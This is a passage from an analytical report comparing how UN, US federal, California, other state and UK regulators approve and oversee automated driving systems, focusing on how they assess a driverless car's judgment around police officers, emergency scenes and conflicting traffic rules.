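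Some of this mismatch may be untidy drafting. A requirement without its own assessment provision can still appear in the safety case, where a conscientious authority will ask about it. But the missing provision matters more when the requirement involves judgment. Without a prescribed method, an assessor can still measure whether the car stopped in an emergency, but to assess its responses to officers, they must first decide which officers, gestures and conflicting signs to include, and then what a good response would be. Two authorities could decide differently, and so approve very different cars without either one misapplying the regulation.

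More detailed checks are possible. China has presented a method for testing compliance with traffic rules that uses 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. The UN drafters have also listed priority vehicles and road-safety agents as topics for the regulation's second phase. A workshop chaired by Canada, France and Japan has begun collecting questions from countries applying the rules. It may propose amendments, so differences between authorities could eventually lead to a clearer text.

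### How careful is careful enough

The regulation requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but sets no numerical pass mark. The draft guidance leaves manufacturers to interpret this standard. They may compare the ADS with a model or reference driver, assess whether it behaves as a careful driver would, or combine approaches. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the latest proposal also requires manufacturers to account for national differences and to select and interpret any data about human drivers appropriately.

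The choice of comparison group can decide the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that all drivers in a city average ten injury crashes per million trips, but sober, attentive drivers average six. An ADS with eight would be safer than the first group but less safe than the second. A competent and careful driver sounds more like a member of the second group. A manufacturer might argue that the wider group is the fairer comparison because it represents the traffic its cars would replace. An authority would then have to decide whether that comparison addresses what the regulation requires.

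Crash figures don't fully measure how carefully an ADS drives, either. An ADS could have an excellent crash record and still regularly pass cyclists so closely that it frightens them. Examining its driving directly would reveal this, but only if someone had first decided what margin a careful driver leaves. The carmakers therefore criticized the standard as unmeasurable and asked for scenario-based metrics and acceptance criteria. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, but the regulators or researchers who wrote them would still have to choose the margin.

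### What comes to light on the road

After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report "critical and significant occurrences" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). The vehicle must also record safety-related data in a standard, retrievable format. The January draft based its reporting thresholds on medical attention and towing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that these could cover a person buying a bandage at a pharmacy or a car towed because of a damaged sensor. Such thresholds may produce too many reports of trivial crashes and still miss serious misjudgments that hurt nobody.

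Regulators are also looking for warning signs that come before a crash. The European Commission tested two such indicators on US driving data containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 in separating crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Both indicators are useful for detecting physical danger, but they may show nothing alarming when a stationary robotaxi holds up an ambulance.

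Some reports may also depend on what the manufacturer promised in its safety case. In July the drafters revised their guidance on failures to reach a mitigated risk condition, the regulation's term for a minimal risk condition. The new text refers to an ADS that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. A car that stopped across a fire station's exit might not count as a failure under that wording if it followed its safety case. The drafters also removed provisions about the chosen stopping place and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision.

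AAMVA proposed a broader record, a central repository showing how often automated vehicles break traffic laws and how serious the consequences are. This would reveal some rule conflicts that end without a crash. Its entries would need careful coding, because crossing a line to make way for an ambulance and crossing it through inattention could otherwise be recorded as the same violation.

### When one AI model does the driving

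Japan has raised a harder problem for safety cases: end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decision. A more traditional ADS may have separate software for identifying an officer, predicting movement and choosing a maneuver. In its paper of 2 October, as GlobalAutoRegs summarize it, Japan says that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less, since they depend less on detailed maps. It also raises concerns that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their results, and to find the cause of an accident.

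Suppose a car crosses a solid line after someone in a vest waves it on. If the software has separate components, investigators may be able to find out whether it mistook a bystander for a road worker or applied a rule that allowed crossing for anyone who waved. An end-to-end system may have no separate rule to inspect. The model may have learned from thousands of examples in which human drivers followed such waves, including some in which they shouldn't have. Developers then make part of the normative judgment when they choose whose driving to use for training and which behavior to reward or correct.

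A manufacturer can still build a safety case from tests of the whole system. It could vary the uniform, gesture, line marking and oncoming traffic, and show how the response changes. But the tests have to cover more combinations if nobody can inspect a rule and confirm that it applies to all of them. Retraining may change responses that earlier tests covered, so the manufacturer would need to repeat enough of those tests to support the same claims.

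Japan proposes first identifying the problems, then discussing possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amending the rules. Such requirements could conflict with the drafters' commitment to technology-neutral regulation. The Netherlands has instead suggested an AI management system covering training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One stated advantage is that it would avoid special AI tests and new approval for model updates. That would suit frequent software releases, but it would rely more on the manufacturer's internal checks just as the model's decisions become harder for outsiders to examine. The group responsible for the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

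## The US federal exemption for Zoox

The United States voted for the UN rules, but its own vehicle law leaves little room for a safety case like the one in Regulation No. 185. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are more like the cut-in formula, because a tester can check compliance by measurement. None of them covers how well an ADS drives. Even so, in July 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, had to decide whether Amazon-owned Zoox could charge for rides in a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

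### Why the standards have to be objective

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to be able to determine in advance whether a vehicle complies. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a standard must by law meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. The test procedures must be objective too. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court took this to mean that repeating a test under identical conditions must give identical results, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

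This protects manufacturers from a regulator that changes its mind, and it lets the regulator prove a violation by repeating the test. It also rules out "considerate" or "competent and careful" as pass criteria on their own, because two honest assessors could watch the same drive and disagree.

A manufacturer may not sell a vehicle that fails an applicable federal standard, but a vehicle that complies needs no federal permission. Most robotaxis and automated heavy trucks on American roads comply and so operate without an exemption, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A robotaxi can be legal under federal rules because it has a brake pedal, even if nobody will ever press it, though some states, such as California, also require permits.

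### From self-certification to Part 555

Zoox also certified its own vehicles at first. In 2022 NHTSA began investigating whether the vehicles, which lack traditional controls, met federal standards, Just Auto reports. It closed the investigation in 2025 by granting Zoox an exemption for demonstrations, on condition that the company remove or conceal any claim that the vehicles met all federal standards. NHTSA's letter setting the terms also barred Zoox from charging fares.

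For a paid service Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555, the regulation that lets manufacturers sell or commercially deploy a limited number of noncompliant vehicles. The law allows four grounds:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or evaluate a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard.
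- The exemption would help to develop or evaluate a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of compliant vehicles.

NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the Safety Act, the law behind the standards. Zoox applied in August 2025, claiming equal overall safety. The agency asked further questions, published a notice in the Federal Register (2026) in March, took comments for 30 days and announced its decision on 30 July. The public could read only a redacted version of the application because Zoox had asked NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential.

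NHTSA's decision exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, which cover windshield defrosting, windshield wiping, lamps and reflectors, rear visibility, brakes, glazing, occupant protection in interior impacts, and occupant protection in crashes. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, the most that current law allows, from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. It had only 105 at the time of the decision, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). An accompanying rule change made vehicles built before an exemption eligible for it, so Zoox's existing fleet could start carrying paying passengers.

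### What equal safety means for brakes

The brake standard, No. 135, is written for cars with a brake pedal. In its basic test with cold brakes, a car has to stop from 100 km/h within 70 meters while the test driver presses the pedal with a force of between 65 and 500 newtons. A Zoox has no pedal, so testers can't follow that procedure, but they can send the brakes an electronic command and measure the stopping distance. NHTSA (2019) was already discussing how to test vehicles that lack traditional controls. In June 2026 the agency proposed amending No. 135 to distinguish between vehicles with and without these controls, while keeping the required level of performance the same.

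When the agency considers an exemption, it checks, in Axios's example, whether the vehicle can stop in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal, or a shorter one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi stops from 100 km/h in 60 meters, 10 meters under the limit, and so does better in this comparison than a car whose brakes barely meet the limit. If its software recognizes a firefighter in the road one second later than an attentive driver would, the robotaxi travels 28 meters in that second and stops 18 meters beyond where the driver would have stopped the other car.

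Equivalence is simpler for some of the other standards. Defrosters and wipers keep the windshield clear for a driver, and a Zoox has no driver. Its sensors need a clear view, but the windshield standards don't cover sensors.

The legal test concerns *overall* safety, so a vehicle that fell slightly short in one respect could in principle make up for it in another. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, suggested in an interview that Zoox did not need this allowance, saying that the systems on its vehicle "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026).

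### No standard for the driver

Morrison was talking about the vehicle's equipment, and added that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the ADS would "operate appropriately". In the decision, which Axios quotes, NHTSA acknowledges that there are no performance requirements for an ADS that replaces a human driver, and says it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding on an exemption.

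This makes sense because the law's benchmark is a compliant vehicle, which can carry any ADS, good or bad. A mediocre ADS therefore doesn't make a Zoox less safe than vehicles the standards already allow. Refusing the exemption because of poor driving would also have held Zoox to a requirement that robotaxis with ordinary controls don't face.

The argument is open to dispute, though. In ordinary English, the "overall safety level" of a driverless car surely includes how well it drives, and NHTSA must also consider the public interest. A bolder agency might have tried to use that wording to demand more. Morrison has instead stressed the limits of the job, telling a national forum that NHTSA's administrator has no "magic wand".

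The agency does collect information about driving. According to Sidley, it asks applicants in its guidance for a safety case, the operational design domain (ODD), any limits on specialized maneuvers, the system's competency in emergencies and its interactions with first responders. The supporting documents that NHTSA (2026) lists for Zoox include an emergency response guide and material on first responder training. Judging by their titles, these help emergency crews handle the vehicle but don't establish how well it responds to them. NHTSA could have learned from such a file what a Zoox does when a stranger in a vest waves it across a solid line, but it had no standard under which to reject the answer.

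### Conditions that do concern driving

The exemption still comes with conditions on how the vehicles drive. The law lets NHTSA grant exemptions on terms the agency considers appropriate, and in the March notice NHTSA interprets this to include terms that serve the public interest and allow it to oversee operations. So although NHTSA can't demand better driving under the equal-safety test, it can restrict the driving and monitor it after granting the exemption.

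NHTSA sets the terms for operating the vehicles through Operational Authorizations, which it can change as the technology develops. A permanent condition of the exemption makes the vehicles subject to these authorizations. NHTSA issues the first one with the exemption so that Zoox can start at once, and Zoox can later ask for wider permissions. The agency reasons that fixed terms don't suit a service that may begin on a few slow streets and later do far more.

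Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the main conditions for Zoox:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not drive in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight.
- Zoox must disclose major software and hardware releases, and report every month on ADS disengagements, lane departures and citations for moving violations.
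- After an incident, Zoox must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods.
- NHTSA may change, suspend or revoke the authorization, and may order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent safety risk.

According to Carrier Management, Zoox must also report inappropriate stops on roads. This goes beyond the general federal reporting order, which covers crashes. Under that order, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an automated driving system between June and December 2025. A long wait behind a broken-down van would not appear in crash reports, but it might count as an inappropriate stop under the exemption.

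These reports bring federal oversight closer to normative judgment than any of the eight standards do. NHTSA's staff will have to read the reports carefully and form a view of what the vehicle should have done, because the number of citations depends partly on how often police issue them, and there is no obvious measure of when a stop becomes inappropriate. The staff can do this because the objectivity requirement applies to standards, not to the terms of an exemption. Baker Donelson notes that the agency also wants the data to help it develop a national standard.

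### The recall over heavy smoke

NHTSA also has powers that don't depend on an exemption. Shortly before the July decision, Zoox recalled its software over a problem with driving in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The vehicles were already on public roads under the demonstration exemption. A manufacturer must remedy a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk even if no standard covers it, so NHTSA's power over defects also applies to a robotaxi whose maker certified it without asking the agency.

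Smoke partly tests driving skill, since the ADS has to detect it and estimate how far it can see. But smoke may also mean that firefighters are working nearby, and then the car has to decide whether to stop, turn back or keep out of a fire engine's way. In an open letter to developers on 8 July, Morrison listed smoke, flares, flashing lights and traffic cones among the things driverless cars had failed to recognize and respond to. NHTSA had also documented cars driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances.

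Sidley reports that Morrison called the inability to respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency". This suggests that the agency may treat poor judgment around emergency crews as a defect, much as it would a failing brake. The weakness of recalls is that somebody has to discover the problem first, and with driverless cars that may well happen on a public road.

### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla took the route that Zoox gave up and certified that its Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, complied with all applicable federal standards. It then put a small number of them into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and data behind the certification, including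 how far Tesla relied on treating certain standards as inapplicable.

Much depends on which standards count as "applicable". A requirement for a brake pedal might mean that every car must have a pedal of that kind, or only that any pedal a car has must be of that kind. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports that Tesla insists the federal rules on manual controls don't apply to the Cybercab. One argument against Tesla is that NHTSA has proposed excepting cars without manual controls from the defrosting and wiping standards, which would hardly be necessary if those standards already left such cars out. Tesla could reply that agencies also amend rules to clarify them, as the proposal for brakes partly does.

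Tesla had answered NHTSA's 21 questions by 6 November, but the public version of its answers contains no information, according to Rivers (2026) in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Tesla ran substitute tests, declared standards inapplicable, or did both.

Rob Grant, a former executive at three self-driving and ride-hailing companies, told Axios in August that the Zoox decision would help Tesla certify its own car. Critics have long doubted Tesla's camera-only driving system, and NHTSA had now stated that ADS performance is not central to meeting the standards. I think that part is right. But the investigation that followed concerns equipment, and the Zoox decision did not establish that a car can meet the existing standards without a brake pedal.

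If Tesla's certification stands, the Cybercab will face no cap of 2,500 vehicles a year, no monthly reports on lane departures and no Operational Authorizations, although crash reporting and recalls will still apply. A dispute about pedals could therefore determine whether a company avoids the closest federal scrutiny of its cars' driving. This difference may disappear, because NHTSA is revising all eight standards from which Zoox needed relief and expects, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, that individual exemptions may become unnecessary. New vehicles would then not be subject to the conditions attached to exemptions, so federal oversight of driving could shrink unless a driving standard is in place by then.

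### The planned standard for driving

NHTSA began work on such a standard in March 2026. The agenda entry, published by the Office of Management and Budget, calls for identifying "behavioral competencies" and assessing them through objective, practicable and repeatable tests. The agency will first ask the public how to assess an ADS. Transport Topics reports that Morrison hopes to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

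To gather the necessary data, NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND with an affiliate of SAE, the engineering standards body. If the consortium takes the full three years from July 2026, it will finish about six months after Morrison's target. In that case, NHTSA would have to either write the final rule before it had all the data or miss the target.

Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway Safety, told Axios that there seemed to be "a finger on the scale" in favor of mass deployment and that there was no evidence yet that the vehicles are safe. Developers would dispute the second claim by pointing to their crash records. But the Zoox decision provides no evidence against it, because its central comparison leaves out how well the vehicles drive. Morrison describes the agency's approach as a balance between enabling innovation and enforcing safety, and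 relies on the power to withdraw the exemption if major problems appear.

### Can an objective standard express judgment?

An objective test can examine a car's judgment if the people who write the test make the judgment first. Suppose a person in a specified police uniform stands at a red light, with no cross traffic, and waves the car through with a specified gesture. The car passes if it sets off within ten seconds and stays below 15 km/h. Instruments can measure all of this. The test's writers make the normative judgment, that an officer's signal outranks a red light, when they choose the correct result. The ten-second limit is somewhat arbitrary, but so are the 70 meters in the brake standard.

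The case of the broken-down van is harder. NHTSA could require a car to cross the solid line once the far lane has been clear for a certain distance, but some states' traffic codes may forbid this. The manufacturer would then have to build a car that passes a federal test by doing something illegal in those states. NHTSA could avoid the problem by testing only behavior that every state allows, but this would leave out many of the conflicts that are most important to resolve.

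A precisely specified test is also easier to prepare for. A developer could train its ADS on the specified uniform and gesture, and the car might still misread a road worker in a faded vest. Varying the clothing, lighting and gestures would help if NHTSA published the range and every laboratory could reproduce each version. But no list of versions will include every clue a human driver uses to tell an official from a van driver trying to help.

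Guidance isn't binding, so it needn't be objective and doesn't have these limits. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket for its first new guidance on automated driving since 2017. According to NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters one at a time, take comments for at least a year and combine the chapters into a final document. The main topics NHTSA names are emergency responder interactions, safety management systems, remote assistance and post-crash behavior. A chapter on responders could describe in plain words what a car should do when an officer's directions contradict a sign. GlobalAutoRegs also lists differing local laws as a possible chapter topic. That chapter could explain how developers should keep track of those laws, but NHTSA can't decide which provision of a state's traffic code takes precedence over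 another.

Developers do not have to follow guidance, but ignoring it may have consequences. Sidley expects it to indicate what NHTSA considers an unreasonable risk, which could influence investigations and recalls. A sentence about officers' hand signals might therefore carry some weight with developers without becoming a test that vehicles must pass.

Congress could go further. Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in late July that would require NHTSA to set minimum safety standards for how automated vehicles interact with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation. A separate House draft would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles such as trucks. Baker Donelson's summary of that draft mentions detecting vulnerable road users, recognizing the limits of the ODD and reaching a minimal risk condition, but not obeying police officers or resolving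 conflicts between rules. The firm reports that efforts in Congress appear to have stalled.

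## California's permits for driverless cars

To carry paying passengers in California, Zoox needs state permits as well as its federal exemption. The permits depend partly on how its vehicles drive. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new permit rules on 28 April 2026. They are the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

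### From test driver to paying passengers

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer starts testing on public roads with a trained test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. It can then apply to test with nobody in that seat. Members of the public may ride in test vehicles, but only for free. Commercial service requires a deployment permit under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

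Before a light vehicle can enter driverless commercial service, its manufacturer must complete 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver and another 50,000 without one. For trucks and other vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds, each requirement is 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 may be driven outside California.

The manufacturer needs new approval for certain changes, such as entering a new area, using a new type of road or raising the top speed by more than 15 mph. For a light vehicle, that means another 25,000 test miles. Software updates are not on the list, though the manufacturer must revise its plan for police and firefighters if an update materially changes how they interact with the car. An update that changes how long the car waits behind a broken-down van would apparently require neither a revised plan nor a new permit.

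A robotaxi company must also meet the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements, which the 2026 rules leave unchanged, according to Inside Global Tech. The commission decides whether companies can carry passengers commercially, so cities have also brought it complaints about how the cars drive. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing 911 calls about cars that blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours.

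According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver in June 2026. Six had received permits to test without one, and only three had received permits to deploy driverless vehicles.

### What 50,000 miles can show

Suppose that failures of some kind happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none in n miles is then

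P = e^(−rn)

The highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible is the rate r at which a test of n miles would have a 5% chance of producing no failures. At that rate, rn is about 3, so for a test of 50,000 miles, r is 3 failures in 50,000 miles, or one in about 16,700. This is the 95% upper bound. A fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 150 miles a day, would have nine failures a day at that rate. To lower the bound to one failure in a million miles, the manufacturer would need to drive three million miles without a failure.

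A car may also never encounter rare situations during testing. If a situation arises once in 100,000 miles on average, there is a 61% chance that it won't arise in one 50,000-mile testing stage, and a 37% chance that it won't arise in either stage. An officer waving cars across a solid line against oncoming traffic might be about that rare. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, enough to encounter such a situation about 615 times. A successful company will therefore get nearly all of its experience with unusual instructions after approval.

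Even when the situation arises during the first stage, the test driver may take over, in which case the road test doesn't show what the automated driving system would have done. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same and that the test miles resemble later service. The California DMV requires testing throughout the operational design domain but sets no minimum number of encounters with police officers, emergency scenes or blocked lanes.

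The rules don't require the 50,000 miles to be free of failures. A manufacturer reports its crashes, system failures and hard braking from the previous year, and the DMV considers them with the rest of the application. The mileage is a minimum amount of experience, with no pass mark. It can expose common faults, since an ADS that misreads a traffic light every 2,000 miles would probably do so about 25 times. But it won't delay an established developer for long. Ten cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a stage in 50 days. Permit holders together logged more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

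### Documents but no driving test

The manufacturer must also describe its safety case, covering 14 elements that include the intended use and its hazards, the ODD, testing, maintenance, remote operations, cybersecurity, incident response and misuse by passengers. It must also describe the evidence for "artificial intelligence safety", which concerns the risks specific to machine learning.

The elements vary in detail. On remote operations, the manufacturer has to explain what triggers a request for help, how quickly staff respond, what they can see, and the average and maximum delays on the connection. The element on interactions with first responders is only a heading. None of the 14 elements mentions conflicts between traffic rules, although the list is a minimum and a manufacturer could add the topic.

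DMV staff read the description and may consult outside experts. They don't automatically receive all the evidence behind it, which may be "highly technical and voluminous", as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. The department also declined to prescribe one safety standard because no single standard covers all of automated driving. Both choices are reasonable for an agency with many applications to read. But staff can't tell from a description whether the test results behind it are sound, only whether the argument is coherent. The DMV can ask for more information, so the depth of its review depends on how often it does.

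Neither set of rules requires an official to ride in the car or examine it on a track, whereas a teenager applying for a California license has to drive with an examiner. Demonstrations by the manufacturer appear in the rules only as one way for the DMV to determine whether a vehicle counts as autonomous.

An ordinary driving test would add little to 50,000 miles of data, but a staged one could add a lot because the examiner can choose rare situations that tend not to come up in those miles. For example, a person in a vest could wave at the car fifty times in one afternoon, sometimes with a badge and sometimes without.

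Before the DMV permits deployment, testing must satisfy it that the automated driving system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury ...". Inside Global Tech notes that the rules don't define unreasonable risk. One DMV reviewer could therefore accept a narrower gap between a car and an oncoming cyclist than another would. Outsiders may have trouble checking either decision, since manufacturers can redact confidential business information from documents released under public records requests.

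### When a car may break the law

California deals with conflicts between traffic law and safety more directly than the UN and EU regulations do. The manufacturer certifies that the ADS is designed to obey state and local traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety of the vehicle's occupants and/or others". A car designed to cross a solid line to avoid a child would meet this requirement.

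The exception is less helpful in the case of the broken-down van, where nobody is in danger. If an ambulance is stuck behind, crossing might well enhance the patient's safety. The manufacturer has to decide in advance how likely that benefit must be for crossing to count as "necessary". The exception also treats occupants and others alike, and doesn't specify what to do when a maneuver makes one group safer and the other less safe.

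For heavy trucks, the DMV wrote a procedure for when an instruction conflicts with the law. Suppose the police close a road and direct a driverless truck onto a detour where it would exceed the legal height or weight limit. A remote worker must follow directions from first responders and traffic-control staff. But the manufacturer must also make sure that the truck can park legally, so that a person has time to judge whether it can take the detour legally and safely. The truck may use an alternate route only if safety requires it to keep moving, so a late delivery is not enough.

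Remote staff also take part in robotaxi decisions. During a traffic stop, they must comply with an officer's commands and may not move the vehicle unless the officer tells them to. They need training for each type of request they handle and a valid driver's license. The DMV has confirmed that a foreign license counts, so the person interpreting a San Francisco police officer's instructions may be in another country.

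### Emergency calls and closed areas

During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. The California State Assembly reports that dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

Since 1 July 2026, operators of light driverless vehicles have had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Officials standing near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice device. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation, and the company must have staff who can immobilize it, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. The 30-second limit applies only to answering, so a car could stay in front of a fire station for much longer without breaching it.

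Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the manufacturer an emergency geofencing message, which identifies the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside must leave and no others may enter. But the two-minute limit covers only the manufacturer's instruction to its fleet. A car going 25 mph can travel more than 0.8 miles in that time, so one could still drive into a fire scene after the message arrives.

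Geofencing avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting instructions. An agency arranges in advance to send messages to the manufacturer, so the car doesn't have to determine whether someone in a vest has authority or what a raised hand means. The system works well for a large fire, when a dispatcher has time to define an area, but it is less useful to the first officer at a crash, who needs the next car to stop immediately. A car's only way out of the area may also cross a solid line, and the rules on geofencing don't specify whether leaving the area or obeying the line comes first.

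### A notice instead of a ticket

In 2025, police in San Bruno watched a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn but had no driver to cite. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees an apparent traffic violation has been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance to the manufacturer. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 if the officer marks the behavior as dangerous. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a company that misses the deadline can lose its permit.

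The department can then demand video, sensor data and the ADS's steering and braking commands. These could help explain a rule conflict, for example by showing whether a car crossed a solid line because it was avoiding a child, obeying a bystander or failing to see the line. The officer must identify the alleged violation in the notice, but not the reason for it, so the DMV would have to investigate the reason itself. The rules don't require the department to publish how many notices police have issued.

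Critics object that the notice carries no fine. A human driver who gets a traffic ticket pays a penalty and can lose their license after enough violations. The California State Assembly found that no penalties were specified for a notice and that it was unclear what the DMV would do with one. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the department told the Los Angeles Times it will review each incident and decide what the company must fix. If the company can't fix the problem or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

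Fines might not achieve much by themselves. Waymo pays its parking tickets, and it received 4,178 of them in San Francisco in 2025, up from 589 in 2024, as its service grew. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that it received another 4,131 by 19 July 2026, and that the fines since January 2025 came to nearly $1 million. Losing part of its service area would probably worry the company more. That threat would be more credible if a published number of violations triggered the restriction, rather than case-by-case discretion as now.

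### Restrictions and reports

Until 2026, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency responders and one collided with a fire truck in August 2023, the department instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The DMV can now order such a cut, limit the areas, road types, weather or hours in which a company operates, or require a person in the vehicle.

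The DMV can act at once against an "imminent hazard", which requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance might qualify, depending on the patient's condition. One that holds up a bus for an hour almost certainly wouldn't, but the DMV could still seek a restriction through the slower procedure.

Manufacturers now report immobilizations too, every month for driverless tests and every quarter for commercial service. They must state how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. These reports would reveal serious failures that cause no crash. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if it happens in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive the car. A robotaxi that waits twenty minutes behind a broken-down van and then drives on by itself wouldn't appear in the figures.

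Another change may hide errors of judgment during testing. Manufacturers used to report disengagements, including those in which a test driver took over for safety. The California DMV dropped these reports because they included precautionary and routine interventions and gave little insight into safety. Manufacturers now have to report a test driver's intervention only if it responds to a malfunction that prevents the ADS from driving reliably. If a test driver brakes because the car is about to obey a bystander's wave, but the software is working as designed, there may be no malfunction to report.

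### California's answers to the four questions

The permit rules set exact limits for answering calls and passing on closures, but not for the driving decisions that officers may be calling about.

| Judgment | Required? | Assessed before approval? | Pass criterion | How failures come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting instructions | Yes, for emergency vehicles, first responders and officers' commands to remote staff | On paper, through certifications, the safety case and a first responder plan | 30 seconds to answer and two minutes to direct the fleet; none for hand signals | Notices, immobilization reports and complaints |
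| Resolving rule conflicts | Partly, through the safety exception and the procedure for truck detours | The manufacturer certifies the ADS's design | A violation must be "necessary" for safety | Notices, if an officer sees the violation |
| Applying open standards | Yes, through the ban on unreasonable risk | DMV staff judge the documents and test data | No numerical limit | Crash reports; hard-braking reports during testing only |

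### Lighter rules in Arizona and Texas

California's rules are more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states that have embraced testing, according to Carrier Atlas. Many California companies took their heavy trucks to states such as Texas because they had no clear way to test them at home.

Arizona's House Bill 2813 (2021) lets a company operate vehicles without a human driver once it has given the state a plan for interacting with police and a written statement that, among other things, the vehicle can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS fails. Texas's Senate Bill 2807 (2025) added a state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles, which also rests largely on the company's own statements. Neither law sets a minimum test mileage or requires a safety case.

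The states differ less in how they assess normative judgment than in the paperwork they require. California also relies on the manufacturer's word that its ADS will obey traffic law, and doesn't send an examiner to check. California's main advantage is that it collects more information before and after approval, and can respond with a limited restriction.

Crash totals can't show which approach is safer. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, but these figures largely reflect where the cars operate. A fair comparison would need crashes per mile on similar roads in each state.

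## Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver

Britain intends to assess how a driverless car drives, partly with a framework adapted from the one for its human driving examiners, whereas California's permit rules don't require an examiner to watch the car drive. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in particular places and circumstances. The government's call for evidence *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* names the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which already grants type approvals, as the body that will authorize vehicles.

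Most of the Act should come into force in late 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). Until then, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver, mainly under older laws.

### The two halves of the test

The UK Parliament defined "safely" as loosely as "legally", requiring the vehicle to travel to an acceptably safe standard. A statement of safety principles is meant to make that standard more specific. The Secretary of State for Transport must prepare the statement after consulting businesses, road users and safety groups, and must then have "particular regard" to it when assessing a vehicle. Nobody can authorize a vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved the first statement, but later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

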